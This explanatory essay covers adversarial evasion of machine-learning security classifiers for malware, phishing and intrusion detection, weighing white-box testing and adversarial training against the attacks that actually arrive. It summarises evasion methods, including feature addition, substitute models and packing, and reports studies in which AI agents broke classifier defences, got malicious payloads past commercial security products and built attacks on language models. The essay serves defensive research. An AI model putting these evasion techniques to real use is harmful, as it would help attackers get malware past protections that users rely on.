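| Adversarial training | Success near 100% beyond the trained size | From 99% to 97%, then below 90% |
| Similarity unpairing | Far fewer changes needed for 90% success | Little loss |
| One keyed AES round | 20% success with 50 bytes and 512 substitutes | Little loss |

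The rows are not strictly comparable. The attackers who beat the hidden positions had up to 4,096 substitutes, eight times as many as the attackers who faced AES. An attacker could also change more than 50 bytes, because the researchers found that most common binary formats have room for more than 1,000 harmless changes near the start of the file. They report that the defended model can still fail when an attacker changes a large number of bytes, even at random. The 20% result therefore applies only to one size of attack and one level of computing power.

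Nasr and colleagues deliberately limited their goal to stopping people from using the published model to attack the private one, and they claim only that. They acknowledge that a white-box attacker with the key could still succeed, as could someone who sends enough files to the real system to find an evasion. They suspect the method works because file types differ so much from one another, and they don't know whether it would work for harder tasks. Telling malicious programs from harmless ones may be such a task, because the useful patterns are subtler and even one round of scrambling might hide them.

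Nicholas Carlini co-wrote both this study and the 2019 guide that advises defenders to assume an informed attacker. The two positions are compatible because the simulated attacker knew how the defence worked and lacked only its secrets, which the guide allows a defender to keep. The study does drop the requirement that the classifier be secure by itself. It aimed to make Magika robust enough that attackers would find some other part of Gmail easier to beat.

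### Measuring the gap for another classifier

In the Magika results, the gap was 55 points with one substitute and nearly disappeared with many, which suggests that a single figure can be misleading. A team should therefore measure the gap at several levels of computing power and report the level beside each result. It might train one substitute, then four, then sixteen, stopping when the success rate no longer rises or when the training requires more computing power than its expected attacker could use.

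Missing knowledge is probably becoming less of an obstacle for attackers. In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that image attacks transferred better as they added substitute models, and reported success rates above 90% even against proprietary models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. Better methods also reduce the time and memory an attack needs. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025), an ordinary attack using four image models as substitutes took 5.4 minutes and 18.4 gigabytes of memory, and succeeded 45.2% of the time on average. A version that used the models more selectively took 3.1 minutes and 11.2 gigabytes, and succeeded 44.4% of the time. These results are for images, so they suggest the trend for malware but don't give the team a figure it can use.

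Those building the substitutes should use only the items listed in the inventory as obtainable by an attacker. If they use the real training data for convenience, the gap will look smaller than it is. They can organise the work around the DUMB cases, changing the data, the architecture or both. A team short of time can leave out class balance, as *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) did when it reduced the eight cases to four.

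The team may also need to change the attack. A white-box tester should let a search run for many steps, but a long search on a substitute can exploit quirks that the target doesn't share. Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, report this effect in malware detectors, where a simple one-step attack transferred better than attacks that refined their changes repeatedly. If the team reuses its best white-box attack on the substitutes, it may overestimate how much its secrets protect the target. It should try attacks designed to transfer, and some simple ones.

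If outsiders can see verdicts, the team should also let its simulated attacker use them. Even a few queries can make up for a poor substitute. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* combined 20 substitutes with feedback from the target and produced successful targeted attacks on images after three queries on average.

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applied a related idea to Android malware. The attacker practises on a substitute to learn a strategy for choosing changes, then uses that strategy against the target, adapting each file to the target's verdicts without seeing any scores. Across 1,764 pairs of substitute and target, this worked 82% more often than transferring files already altered on the substitute. For example, if the transferred files had succeeded 40% of the time, the strategy would have succeeded about 73% of the time. Across seven detectors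 and three sets of features, the attacker evaded detection 78.8% of the time on average, even though the substitutes had learned from different data.

McFadden and colleagues gave every attack they compared the same set of permitted changes, so the differences in their results came from how well each attack used those changes. The detectors were research models, and a commercial product with several layers might do better. But the result suggests that a team that measures only the transfer of finished files, and treats the failures as protection, may overestimate its defence, because an attacker who can see the detector's verdicts may need only a few more attempts.

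When the same researchers moved from measuring attacks to training detectors against them, they switched to a white-box attacker. They argued that a defender has complete access to its own model and so does not need a substitute, and that a black-box test does not separate the model's robustness from the difficulty of finding an evasion from outside.

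## Checking whether worst-case hardening stops the attacks that arrive

A white-box test leaves the classifier unchanged, so a team that tests against an unrealistic attacker loses some time and can set the result aside. Hardening changes the classifier to make it resist attack, and every customer gets the changed product. If the team hardens it against the wrong attacker, customers may lose some detection of ordinary malware and gain no protection against the attacks they face. A team can therefore reasonably run a white-box test and still decide not to train against the same attacks.

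### How adversarial training works and what it costs

The best-known way to harden a classifier is adversarial training. Each round has three steps:

1. Take a batch of training files with their correct labels.
2. Attack the current model to find, for each file, an altered version that the model gets badly wrong.
3. Adjust the model's parameters so that it labels the altered versions correctly, often along with the originals.

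The team then repeats this with new batches. It usually has to run the attack again each time, because alterations that fooled the old parameters may not fool the new ones. In terms of the worst-case loss defined earlier, the team is looking for the parameters $\theta$ that achieve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in A(x)} L(f_\theta(x'),y)\Big].$$

The attack approximates the maximum, and the training lowers it. The set of permitted changes, $A(x)$, determines what the model learns to resist. Using a badly chosen $A(x)$ in training therefore changes the model itself, whereas using it in a test only makes the result misleading.

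Adversarial training takes more computing because a five-step gradient attack requires five extra gradient calculations for every batch. It can also reduce accuracy on unaltered files. The model has to give the same answer for every permitted version of a file, so it can't rely on details that the attacker could alter, even if they help with ordinary files. Some harmless files will resemble altered malicious ones, and the model may start to flag them. The team can raise the threshold to bring false alarms back down, but the classifier will then miss more malware.

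*PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) reports that an undefended classifier correctly labelled 96.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, while the best white-box adversarially trained model in the comparison labelled 85.3% correctly. On ImageNet, a larger and harder image collection, accuracy was 80.4% and 63.0% respectively. Magika lost only two points when trained with small changes, but more when trained with larger ones.

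### Training against one attack and facing another

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* compares two kinds of adversarial training on the same detector, which converts each Windows program into an image and classifies the image. Because malware changes over time, the researchers simulated monthly updates to the detector, each using 500 newly labelled programs and a larger set of older ones. They ran five updates on data from 2024 and tested each updated detector on the following month's malware.

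The white-box attack alters each pixel of the picture by up to 2 or 8 of the 255 steps of brightness. The attack does not require turning the altered picture back into a program that runs. The black-box attack, MalGuise, alters the program itself. It changes the route the computer takes through the code without changing what the program does, and uses the detector's scores to choose between possible changes.

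The researchers trained six versions of the detector on pixel changes and two on programs that MalGuise had altered. They ran both attacks on all eight, and on a version with no adversarial training. To make the success rates comparable, they attacked only malware that all nine versions already caught. The table gives average results for five versions.

| Attacks used in training | Success of larger pixel attack | Success of MalGuise | Unaltered malware caught | Hours per update |
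|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| Small pixel changes | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| Larger pixel changes | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| MalGuise, on new programs only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise, on old and new programs | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

Training against one attack didn't reliably protect against the other. The pixel attack, even with small changes, always succeeded against the versions trained on MalGuise. MalGuise's success rate was between 10.2% and 15.0% against the six versions trained on pixel changes, compared with 12.9% against the version trained on neither attack. These rates varied so much from month to month that the differences mean little. An owner who chose the version in the third row would have given up almost 13 points of ordinary detection for no dependable gain against MalGuise.

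Protection was narrow even within one kind of attack. Training on small pixel changes cut their success rate from 100% to 3.2%, but larger changes still succeeded about three quarters of the time.

Training on realistic attacks worked well only when the researchers limited it to the new programs. It then more than halved MalGuise's success rate with almost no loss of ordinary detection. Including the older programs reduced the success rate by less than two more percentage points, while detection of unaltered malware fell from 70.0% to 31.3%. Each update also took over 18 hours, compared with about 15 minutes without adversarial training.

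The two attackers differed both in what they knew and in what they could change, so these results don't show that white-box attacks in general are poor training material. The researchers attribute the results to the kind of change, since the pixel attack spreads tiny changes over the whole picture while MalGuise makes a few local ones. A white-box attack that had to produce working programs might have given more useful training, but they didn't try one. MalGuise's low success rate may also be specific to this detector. On the same malware, it succeeded over 90% of the time against a detector that reads a program's raw bytes.

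### Cases where protection did carry over

An earlier study, *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022), had more encouraging results. It covers text classification, malware classification and the detection of botnets, which are networks of infected computers under an attacker's control. It reports that training on unrealistic attacks, which are easy to produce, could protect a model against realistic ones, which are harder to produce, but only under specific conditions. A team can train on the unrealistic attacks to save effort, as long as it measures the result on realistic ones.

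Drichel and colleagues also had some success with unrealistic training material in their 2024 work on malware-generated domain names. They trained a classifier by alternating between two kinds of white-box attack. One produced valid domain names, and the other altered the numbers that represent a name inside the model, often in ways that no real name could match. The classifier resisted most of the attacks that produced valid names better than classifiers trained on only one kind did.

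The researchers then tested this classifier on attacks it had not seen in training. They had noticed two gaps in their training data, one in punctuation and one in name length, and wrote a simple attack to exploit each. Hardening reduced the share of names the classifier missed from 99.9% to 40.0% for those with altered punctuation, and from 96.0% to 2.4% for those with altered length.

Hardening didn't reduce accuracy on ordinary names either. Drichel and colleagues tested the classifiers on 373 million harmless names from a company's network and on malicious names from 46 generators. On average, the hardened classifiers did better than the unhardened ones. So although adversarial training commonly reduces clean accuracy, it doesn't always do so.

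The protection was uneven, however. One white-box attack still got 96% of its names past the hardened classifier, even though the training had included that attack. The researchers also tested names from four published black-box attacks that they had not used in training. In the one training run for which they give a full breakdown, training against 32 white-box attacks reduced the share of names missed from 78% to 48% for one black-box attack and from 25% to 18% for another. It made no useful difference to the other two, where the share stayed at 74% for one and went from 79% to 80% for the other.

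### Classifiers that added content can't fool

A model that learns from examples of attacks may not resist other attacks. Another approach is to build the model so that a whole class of attacks can't work. Many of the evasions described earlier only added material to a malicious input, because removing something might have broken it. A monotone classifier's maliciousness score never falls when an input gains a feature, so adding harmless-looking content can't get a file that is already classified as malicious past it, even if the attacker knows the model's parameters.

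*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) explains why ordinary detectors lack this property. Many add up evidence for and against, so harmless features can cancel malicious ones. Suppose a file has two suspicious features worth +2 and +1, and the detector flags any total above 0. An attacker can add seven harmless-looking features worth −0.5 each, which lowers the total from 3 to −0.5, and the file passes with both suspicious features still in it.

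Their own detector, MalSets, examines Android apps. It converts each feature of an app, such as a permission or the name of a function, into a list of numbers. For each position in the list, it keeps only the largest number that any of the app's features produced. It then multiplies these maximums by weights that can't be negative and adds up the results. If $S$ is the app's set of features, $\phi_j(s)$ is the $j$-th number for feature $s$, and $b$ is a constant, the score is

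$$f(S) = b + \sum_j w_j \max_{s \in S} \phi_j(s), \qquad w_j \ge 0 .$$

Adding a feature to $S$ can raise a maximum or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it. No weight is negative, so the score can't fall either. If some weights were negative, an attacker could lower the score by raising the maximums they apply to. Summing each position's numbers instead of keeping the largest would also have kept the score from falling, because MalSets produces no negative numbers, but a version that did this was slightly worse at ordinary detection.

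Herzog and colleagues used 224,965 Google Play apps dated 2021 to 2024. They trained the detectors on the first year, updated them monthly, and measured the results over 30 months. Their five simulated attackers could add up to 100 pieces of code taken from harmless apps. The least informed attacker added code at random, and the best informed, the white-box attacker, had the model. None of them got any detected app past MalSets. Against a version of MalSets that allowed negative weights, the white-box attacker succeeded 96.5% of the time.

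With no attacks, the restriction on weights lowered MalSets' F1 score from 48.1 to 38.4 out of 100, a loss of about a fifth. This happened because a monotone classifier can't treat anything as a sign that an app is harmless. If a malicious app stands out only because it lacks something that harmless apps have, the classifier can't flag it without also flagging harmless apps. Three other monotone detectors in the same tests scored 23%, 37% and 65% lower than their unrestricted versions.

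MalSets scored higher than the unrestricted version when the white-box attacker altered every malicious app. In this test, the altered apps also entered the monthly updates, in which a simulated analyst labelled 400 apps for the detector to learn from. The unrestricted version's score fell to 36.7, and to 30.3 when the attacker also tried to keep the altered apps from being selected for labelling. MalSets scored 38.4 in both cases. The restriction therefore lowered the score by almost ten points when nobody attacked and raised it by about two to eight points when the attacker altered every malicious app, so its value to a team depends on how much of the team's malware arrives altered in this way.

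The same test also gives some support for learning from attacks as they arrive. The white-box attacker's success rate against the unrestricted version fell from 96.5% to about 25% once the updates included altered apps. That result depended on analysts labelling apps every month and on the attacker altering every malicious app, which gave the analysts plenty of examples.

The monotone guarantee covers only apps that the detector already catches, and only if all their original features are still visible after the change. It doesn't cover an attacker who removes suspicious features or hides them through obfuscation. It also doesn't prevent poisoning, in which an attacker might put malicious features into harmless apps to corrupt later training. Liang and colleagues evaded Chrome's old phishing filter just as reliably by removing features as by adding them, and a filter with no negative weights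 would have stopped only the additions.

The guarantee also requires features that an attacker can add without reducing others. Android permissions meet this requirement, and Herzog and colleagues chose Android partly because their detectors describe the whole app as a set of such features. Windows detectors often use byte frequencies as well, and raising one of these lowers the others. A monotone design could protect the part of a Windows detector that uses addable features, but an attacker might still get past the rest.

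### Hardening against a narrower attacker

Sitawarin and colleagues argue that defenders should train against a weaker attacker. They want a system to first use every ordinary protection, such as keeping the parameters secret, hiding scores, and watching for repeated queries, and then to train against the attacks these measures can't stop. The attacker they assume downloads a public model made for the same task, builds an evasion against it, and hopes the evasion also works on the defended model. This attacker can't train a substitute model or learn from a long series of queries.

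PubDef, a defence by Sitawarin and colleagues, trains a model on images altered to fool three or four public models. Those models don't change during training, so the defender can prepare all the altered images in advance. The researchers estimate that 50 rounds of PubDef training take about half as long as white-box adversarial training.

The researchers first considered training a separate model against attacks from each of four public models and choosing between the trained models at random. This would have given 73% accuracy under attack if attacker and defender both played as well as possible. Training one model against all four attacks at once gave over 90% accuracy against each. The researchers also grouped the public models by training method, and leaving out either of two groups cut accuracy under attack by around 30%.

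They then tested PubDef against 11 attack methods on 24 public models, 264 combinations in total. The table shows accuracy on unaltered pictures and against the most successful combination.

| Model | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.3% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| White-box adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
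| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef protected better against this attacker than white-box training did, and it lost much less clean accuracy. It was trained on only three or four of the 264 combinations, but the others lowered its accuracy under attack by just 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.6 on ImageNet.

But PubDef has almost no protection against stronger attackers. A white-box attack reduced its accuracy to 0%. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who could make 1,000 queries and see the model's scores reduced it to 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for the model with white-box training. Adding random noise to the inputs raised these figures to 79.8% and 78.9% respectively, so it did cover the weakness to query attacks, but it also lowered PubDef's accuracy on unaltered pictures to 88.9%.

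A team considering this approach can use its inventory of leaks to check whether the narrower attacker is realistic. Sitawarin and colleagues say that PubDef is the wrong choice if customers can extract the parameters. They also concede that a determined attacker with enough money could train a private substitute, as the simulated attackers did in the Magika tests. They suggest that malware detection suits their assumptions because the defender catches the attacker as soon as an attack fails. This may be true of an intruder inside a company's network, but someone who sends test files to their own email account risks little. PubDef's results also come from images with small changes, so a malware team would have to repeat the comparison with working files.

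### A simpler model with no added defence

elShehaby and Matrawy suggest that a team may not need adversarial training at all. They tested about 2,200 configurations of an intrusion detector against white-box attacks, using networks with one to five hidden layers and between 12 and 123 features. Extra layers made the detector easier to evade, and so in general did extra features, although 12 features were sometimes worse than 30. Their preferred "no-defense defense" had one hidden layer and 30 features. It trained in about eight seconds and had an F1 score of 0.995 on ordinary traffic. Under large changes, attacks succeeded against it less than 30% of the time, while they succeeded more than half the time against deeper networks with adversarial training.

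This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the deeper networks also used all 123 features, which gave the attacker more to change. A small model with adversarial training might have done better than either.

The small model may also be less robust than it appears. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute part of its robustness to gradient masking by ReLU, a common neural network component whose output and gradient are both zero when its input is negative. All three attacks in this study used gradients, so they may have missed evasions that still exist. The attacks also changed features directly, and the study did not test whether the altered traffic would still work. The result is a good reason to include a small, plain model in any comparison of defences, but the team should attack that model without gradients before relying on it.

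### Testing with attacks that have already arrived

A team can check whether hardening would have helped against the attacks it has seen. It needs malicious files that attackers altered to avoid detection, which it may find in incident reports, customer complaints, and later discoveries of files the classifier missed. It should group these files by campaign or method and keep some whole groups out of training, because a random split may put near-copies of the same file in both training and testing. Where the dates are reliable, it makes sense to hold back the most recent groups.

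The team then compares three versions of the classifier: the current one, one retrained in the ordinary way, and one with hardening. The two new versions should use the same training files, apart from the altered files that the hardening adds. The comparison has four steps:

1. Set each version's threshold so that all three raise false alarms on the same share of harmless files.
2. Run all three on the held-back attacks and on recent malware that nobody altered to avoid detection.
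3. Check the false alarms again on harmless files that played no part in setting the thresholds.
4. Record which files each version catches and how long its training took.

The comparison includes a retrained version because many of the held-back files will have got past the current classifier. Those files got through because of its particular mistakes, so almost any new version will catch some of them. In the Magika tests, retraining with a different seed was enough to stop many evasions. A team that compared only the current and hardened versions might credit hardening with an improvement that ordinary retraining would also have produced.

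Suppose the team holds back 200 altered files. The retrained version misses 60 and the hardened version misses 54. The hardened version catches 14 files that the retrained one missed, but misses 8 that the retrained one caught. If hardening made no real difference, a split of these 22 files at least this uneven would happen by chance about 29% of the time. The evidence is even weaker because files from the same campaign tend to pass or fail together. If the hardened version also misses 500 of 10,000 ordinary malicious files, compared with 300 for the retrained one, hardening has clearly reduced detection of ordinary malicious files without clear evidence that it catches more altered ones.

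A team with few recorded attacks can make its own, using several methods that produce working files. It can then leave each method out of training in turn and test on the one left out, as Drichel and colleagues did. The team should include the methods closest to the attacks its analysts have seen, even if those methods are much simpler than a white-box attack.

A set of recorded attacks includes only those that somebody noticed, so it may lack the most successful evasions. Old files also can't show how attackers would adapt to a new model, so a hardened version that does well on them still needs a test with adaptive attacks.

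## Allowing for attackers who become more skilled

The third premise of the case for white-box testing is that attackers will become more skilled while a model is in use, so a test should cover everyone who might attack it during that time, not only those whose attacks have already been recorded. Shannon defended the assumption of a fully informed enemy as realistic "in the long run", which for a classifier lasts until its owner replaces it.

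The argument goes as follows:

1. Researchers find a way to evade a type of classifier and publish their method.
2. Someone turns the method into a tool.
3. People who could not have devised the method use the tool.
4. A defence that worked only because few people had the skill to beat it stops working, although nobody has changed the model.

There is good evidence that methods become tools and that the tools need less expertise. Whether criminals then use them is a separate matter.

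### From published methods to tools

*Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (Demetrio, Biggio and Roli, 2022) describes SecML Malware, a programming library for testing Windows malware detectors. The library contains most of the attacks that the paper surveys, the earliest from 2017. Some need the model's parameters, and others need only its outputs. A companion program lets people run the attacks by typing commands, with "no coding skills required".

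The attacks also needed fewer queries than before. One black-box method in the paper evaded a tree-based detector after 10 to 500 queries, whereas earlier methods had typically needed tens of thousands. Demetrio and his co-authors used this method to alter a well-known piece of ransomware (malware that locks files until the victim pays) to evade a detector of their own. They then submitted it to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many commercial products. The number of products that flagged it fell from 59 to 40. This was a single file, chosen as an illustration, and most of the products still caught it. People can use the tool without programming, but they still need some malware and a way to judge whether an altered file will get past the intended target.

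### The malware evasion contests

In August 2019, a group of security companies held the first Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition. They gave entrants 50 working malicious programs and full copies of three detectors that detected all 50. Two of the detectors were neural networks that read a program's raw bytes, and the third used decision trees and hand-designed features. Entrants had to alter the programs to evade the detectors without changing how the programs behaved in a sandbox. They earned one point for each detector that each program evaded, for a maximum of 150.

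Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2020) report in *No Need to Teach New Tricks to Old Malware* that their team evaded all three detectors. Another entrant, Jakub Debski of the antivirus company ESET, provisionally scored 133 points. He beat the two neural networks by adding harmless text to the programs, according to ESET's *Evading machine learning detection in a cyber-secure world*. Skylight Cyber had published the same kind of attack on Cylance the month before.

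Microsoft and the security company CUJO AI made the 2020 contest harder for attackers. Entrants could first submit their own detectors, which had to raise false alarms on less than 1% of harmless files, miss less than 10% of malware, and return a result within five seconds. Two entries qualified, and the organisers added a third detector. The attackers then received 50 malicious programs and could see only the detectors' output.

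Ceschin and colleagues first repeated their 2019 approach, which earned 44 points, 36 against the organisers' detector and 8 against the one they had submitted. They then worked out what each detector relied on and disguised the programs accordingly, using simple, well-known techniques, and earned all 150 points. Hiding the parameters had made the contest harder but did not protect any of the detectors.

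The team later released its code and a website where people could alter programs and test them against several detectors, including those from the contests. This made a method that had won a specialist competition available to people who had not entered it.

The contests are weaker evidence about complete security products, because the detectors examined files without running them and had no other layers of protection. The successful entrants were also experienced malware researchers, so their results do not show how many other people could have done the same.

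### AI agents as attackers

Even with a library of attacks, someone usually has to adapt one to the defence in question. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents, which are language models that can write programs, run them and respond to the results, could do this work. The benchmark contains 51 working implementations of published defences for image classifiers, and 24 simplified ones from a course that teaches people to attack such defences. Each agent received a defence's code and 1,000 images, which it could alter within a fixed limit. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy fell below half its usual level.

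In the final version of their study, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their best combination of agents broke 87% of the course exercises but only 37% of the real defences. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the newer Claude Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Sonnet 3.5 broke 13% of the real defences and Opus 4 broke 30%. In the earlier version, an attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model.

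The earlier version also reports that the best single agent broke 11 of the 51 real defences, failed to get 20 running in a usable form, and couldn't calculate gradients for another nine. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of a programming library. Much of the protection therefore came from awkward old code, which may not delay agents for long as they get better at programming.

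These agents attacked image classifiers using the classifiers' code and did not have to keep a program working, so their success rates do not estimate how often they would evade malware detectors. Published attacks had already broken some of the defences and may have been in the models' training data, although giving the agents the earlier attack papers did not help them much.

A later study, *Claudini* (2026), found that agents with a library of more than 30 existing attacks could devise stronger white-box attacks on language models, but did significantly worse without the library. If the same is true of malware, published tools will help attackers develop new methods as well as repeat old ones.

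The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tracks automated cyber skill more generally by estimating the length of the tasks that AI models can complete by themselves. According to CyberScoop, a security news site, length is the time a human expert would need, and the model has to succeed 80% of the time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, 2026) gives the institute's February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The previous November, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends, and AISI does not know whether a faster one has begun.

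Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that in a separate AISI test, Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six out of ten attempts. None of these figures measures evasion of classifiers. They are a reason to expect more capable attackers in general, but not any particular method of attack.

### Why more skill may not mean white-box attacks

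Better tools also speed up simpler attacks. Suppose a simple attack takes two hours and a white-box attack takes forty. If new tools make both ten times faster, the simple attack takes 12 minutes and the white-box attack takes four hours. An attacker who only wants to get a file through still has no reason to choose the white-box attack. That would change if the time needed for white-box attacks fell faster than the time needed for simple ones, or if defenders blocked the simple ones.

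In *BypassGym*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) show that agents can often get malicious payloads past security products without a model's parameters. They had five inexpensive language models try to get three known payloads past six commercial products that protect Windows computers. In their standard form, the payloads got through in 3 of 18 combinations of payload and product. The agents succeeded in 71 of 90 runs, sometimes in less than ten minutes. One product stopped none of its 15 runs, while another stopped ten.

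A run counted as a success if the product did not stop the program, even if it raised an alert that an analyst might have acted on. The test covered whole products, so it did not measure how well any classifier inside them performed. But the results suggest that attackers with cheap automated help may have little need for white-box methods.

The same study supports the argument about tools. The researchers gave the agents a collection of published evasion techniques, which made up for expertise the agents lacked. Without it, one agent's successes fell from 17 out of 18 to 13, and another's from 15 to 9.

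In *PACEbench* (2025), no agent bypassed an up-to-date web application firewall, which filters out attacks on a website. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) used the same benchmark and also concluded that agents could not get past current defences. The agents in *BypassGym* attacked a different kind of product, so the difference in results does not show how much agents improved between the tests.

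Advocates of white-box testing can reply that expertise accounts for a larger share of the effort in a white-box attack than in a simple one. If so, automating expertise would narrow the gap between them. The *AutoAdvExBench* results fit this view, but neither that study nor *BypassGym* compared the effort required for both kinds of attack on the same target. Growth in attackers' skill is a good reason to give the simulated attacker more time, more queries and better tools, but the decision to also provide the model's parameters has to be based on the team's inventory of what attackers can obtain.

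### Service life and replacement time

Testers have to look further ahead when a model takes longer to replace. Suppose one classifier is an email filter that its provider retrains in the cloud every week, and another is fixed inside a device that nobody can update for five years. Suppose also that evading either would take ten years at the speed attackers can work when it is released, but that their speed doubles each year.

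Attackers complete one year's worth of the work in the first year, two in the second and four in the third, for a total of seven. In the fourth year they work at eight times the original speed and finish the remaining three years' worth in about four and a half months. The device is then open to evasion for the rest of its service life, which is more than a year and a half. A test based only on the attackers of the launch year would have passed the device, because they would need ten years, twice its service life.

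The filter does much better if every retraining forces attackers to start again. Even in the fifth year, attackers can do in one week only what would have taken them 16 weeks at their original speed, and they need to do 520 weeks' work at that speed.

But attackers may not have to start again. Someone who obtains one version of the filter, or trains a good substitute for it, can work on that copy for years, just as they could with the device. As the Magika tests showed, their evasions may still work after retraining. If an attacker who has beaten one version needs a day to adapt the evasion to the next, they can evade the filter for six days out of every seven, which makes it little better than the device.

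The contests and *BypassGym* give some idea of how well replacing a model works in practice. The detector that Ceschin and colleagues built for the 2020 contest caught 89% of 594 altered programs from the 2019 contest, although they had not trained it on those programs. New attacks, including the team's own, then evaded it. Replacing the model stopped most of the old evasions but did not make new ones very difficult.

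Yuan and colleagues ran their 71 successful programs again one to four weeks later, after giving the products a day to install updates, and 62 still worked. If updates kept stopping them at the same rate, half would still work after somewhere between 5 and 20 weeks. These programs had run only in a laboratory, though, and vendors might respond faster to an evasion in wide use.

A team should therefore measure replacement time from the first successful evasion until customers have a version that stops it. This includes the time taken to notice the evasion, build the new version, and deliver it. Weekly retraining helps little if the team takes two months to notice an evasion, or if many customers put off installing updates.

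For the device, the team can fix only the weaknesses that it finds in testing before release. Owners then have five years to take the device apart and study the model, and the team can't reliably forecast how skilled they will become. If AISI's two estimated trends continued for five years, the length of the tasks would grow by a factor of about 180 or about 7,000, and neither figure measures evasion. A white-box test with a generous attack budget is therefore prudent, even if nobody could carry out such an attack today. The test can't include methods that nobody has invented yet, so the team should also consider building in a secure way to update the model.

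The provider of the cloud filter can test against the attackers it faces now, as long as it repeats the test regularly. It should also give its testers an evasion that worked on the previous version and measure how long they take to adapt it to the new one. If they can adapt it faster than the provider can notice an evasion and replace the model, retraining alone no longer gives enough protection.

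## Comparing the worst case with the attacks that occur

To test its filter against current attackers, a provider has to find out how they work. Critics of worst-case hardening think attack records already show this well enough to act on. They think attackers get past classifiers with simple tricks while defenders spend money on stopping other kinds of attack.

### Why attackers may never try the worst case

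The critics argue that an attacker wants passwords or an infected computer, and evades a classifier only to get them. If several methods would work, the attacker will normally choose the easiest. Blocking a difficult method therefore prevents nothing while an easy one still works, because anyone it stops can switch. If the hardening also makes the classifier less accurate, the defender ends up worse off.

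In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues make an influential version of this argument, describing Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers stop bulk attacks, including attempts to learn about the system through many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. Because the system combines several layers and delays its response, a spammer learns little from it. An attacker who could evade one model perfectly would still have to get past the rest of the system.

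Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. They found 88 on attacks against machine learning, and 78 of those considered only deep learning. Just three gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's working time.

A 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector suggests why working time matters. Entrants had no access to the model and had to use as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on what they knew about phishing. Researchers who measure effort in queries would rate the winners' attack as easier, but it may have taken more work.

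In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue that criminals can get malware past antivirus products more easily by packing it, which disguises its contents using readily available tools, than by computing changes that fool the classifier. They also think that an attacker with enough access to learn everything about a model usually has simpler ways to do harm. For example, someone who could secretly alter a hospital scan to fool a diagnostic model could change the patient's record instead.

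elShehaby and Matrawy reach the same conclusion about network intrusion detection, where they say that most defences against gradient-based attacks cost a lot for little return. They cite Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of real gradient-based attacks, so on this point their 2026 paper repeats the earlier evidence and doesn't add to it.

### One month of phishing pages

Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems that caused harm. They found no evidence that a real attacker had used gradients or the kind of optimised input that researchers study.

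They then obtained data from a security company with a commercial phishing detector that used deep learning. In July 2022 alone, about 9,000 phishing pages scored so close to the detector's threshold that experts had to judge them. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The obvious remedy for those pages is broader training data rather than adversarial training.

The researchers examined a small number of the remaining pages by hand and found tricks that had been known for decades. The website for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 "evasive" pages. A case record on PromptRiskDB, which appears to describe the same sample, lists how often each trick was used. Phishers changed the style of the company's name 25 times, blurred its logo 23 times and used cropping 20 times. They left out the name 16 times and the logo 13 times. The record's counts,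 including those for other tricks, total 147, so if they refer to the same 100 pages, some pages used more than one trick.

None of these tricks requires a copy of the model. The sample is good evidence that simple methods could still confuse a modern detector, and that phishers were using them. It doesn't prove the general claim in the paper's title. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged this at the end of their presentation, where they asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

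A defender also needs to know whether attackers search systematically for a model's weak points without using gradients. Nasr and colleagues point out that someone attacking Magika could use fuzzing, which means trying random changes and keeping the ones that work best. They expect this attacker to follow much the same strategy as their white-box attack, but without a gradient to guide the search. A record with no gradient-based attacks could therefore still include attackers who search this way.

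### Evasions that nobody notices

A case reaches a public database only if someone notices it, works out what happened and reports it. A company that finds malware on its network may never learn how the file got past its filter. If it does find out, it may prefer not to publish the details.

The phishing data has a different gap, because it includes only pages that the detector could not classify confidently. A page confidently labelled harmless would not have reached the experts by this route, and an attacker with a copy of the model can aim for that label. The hacking tool that Skylight Cyber altered to evade Cylance scored 999 out of 1,000 for harmlessness, so a check limited to uncertain classifications would have missed it. An attacker who made the smallest change that worked would have stopped near the threshold, where the experts could see the page. The sample was therefore more likely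 to include attackers who made minimal changes than attackers who aimed for a confident harmless label.

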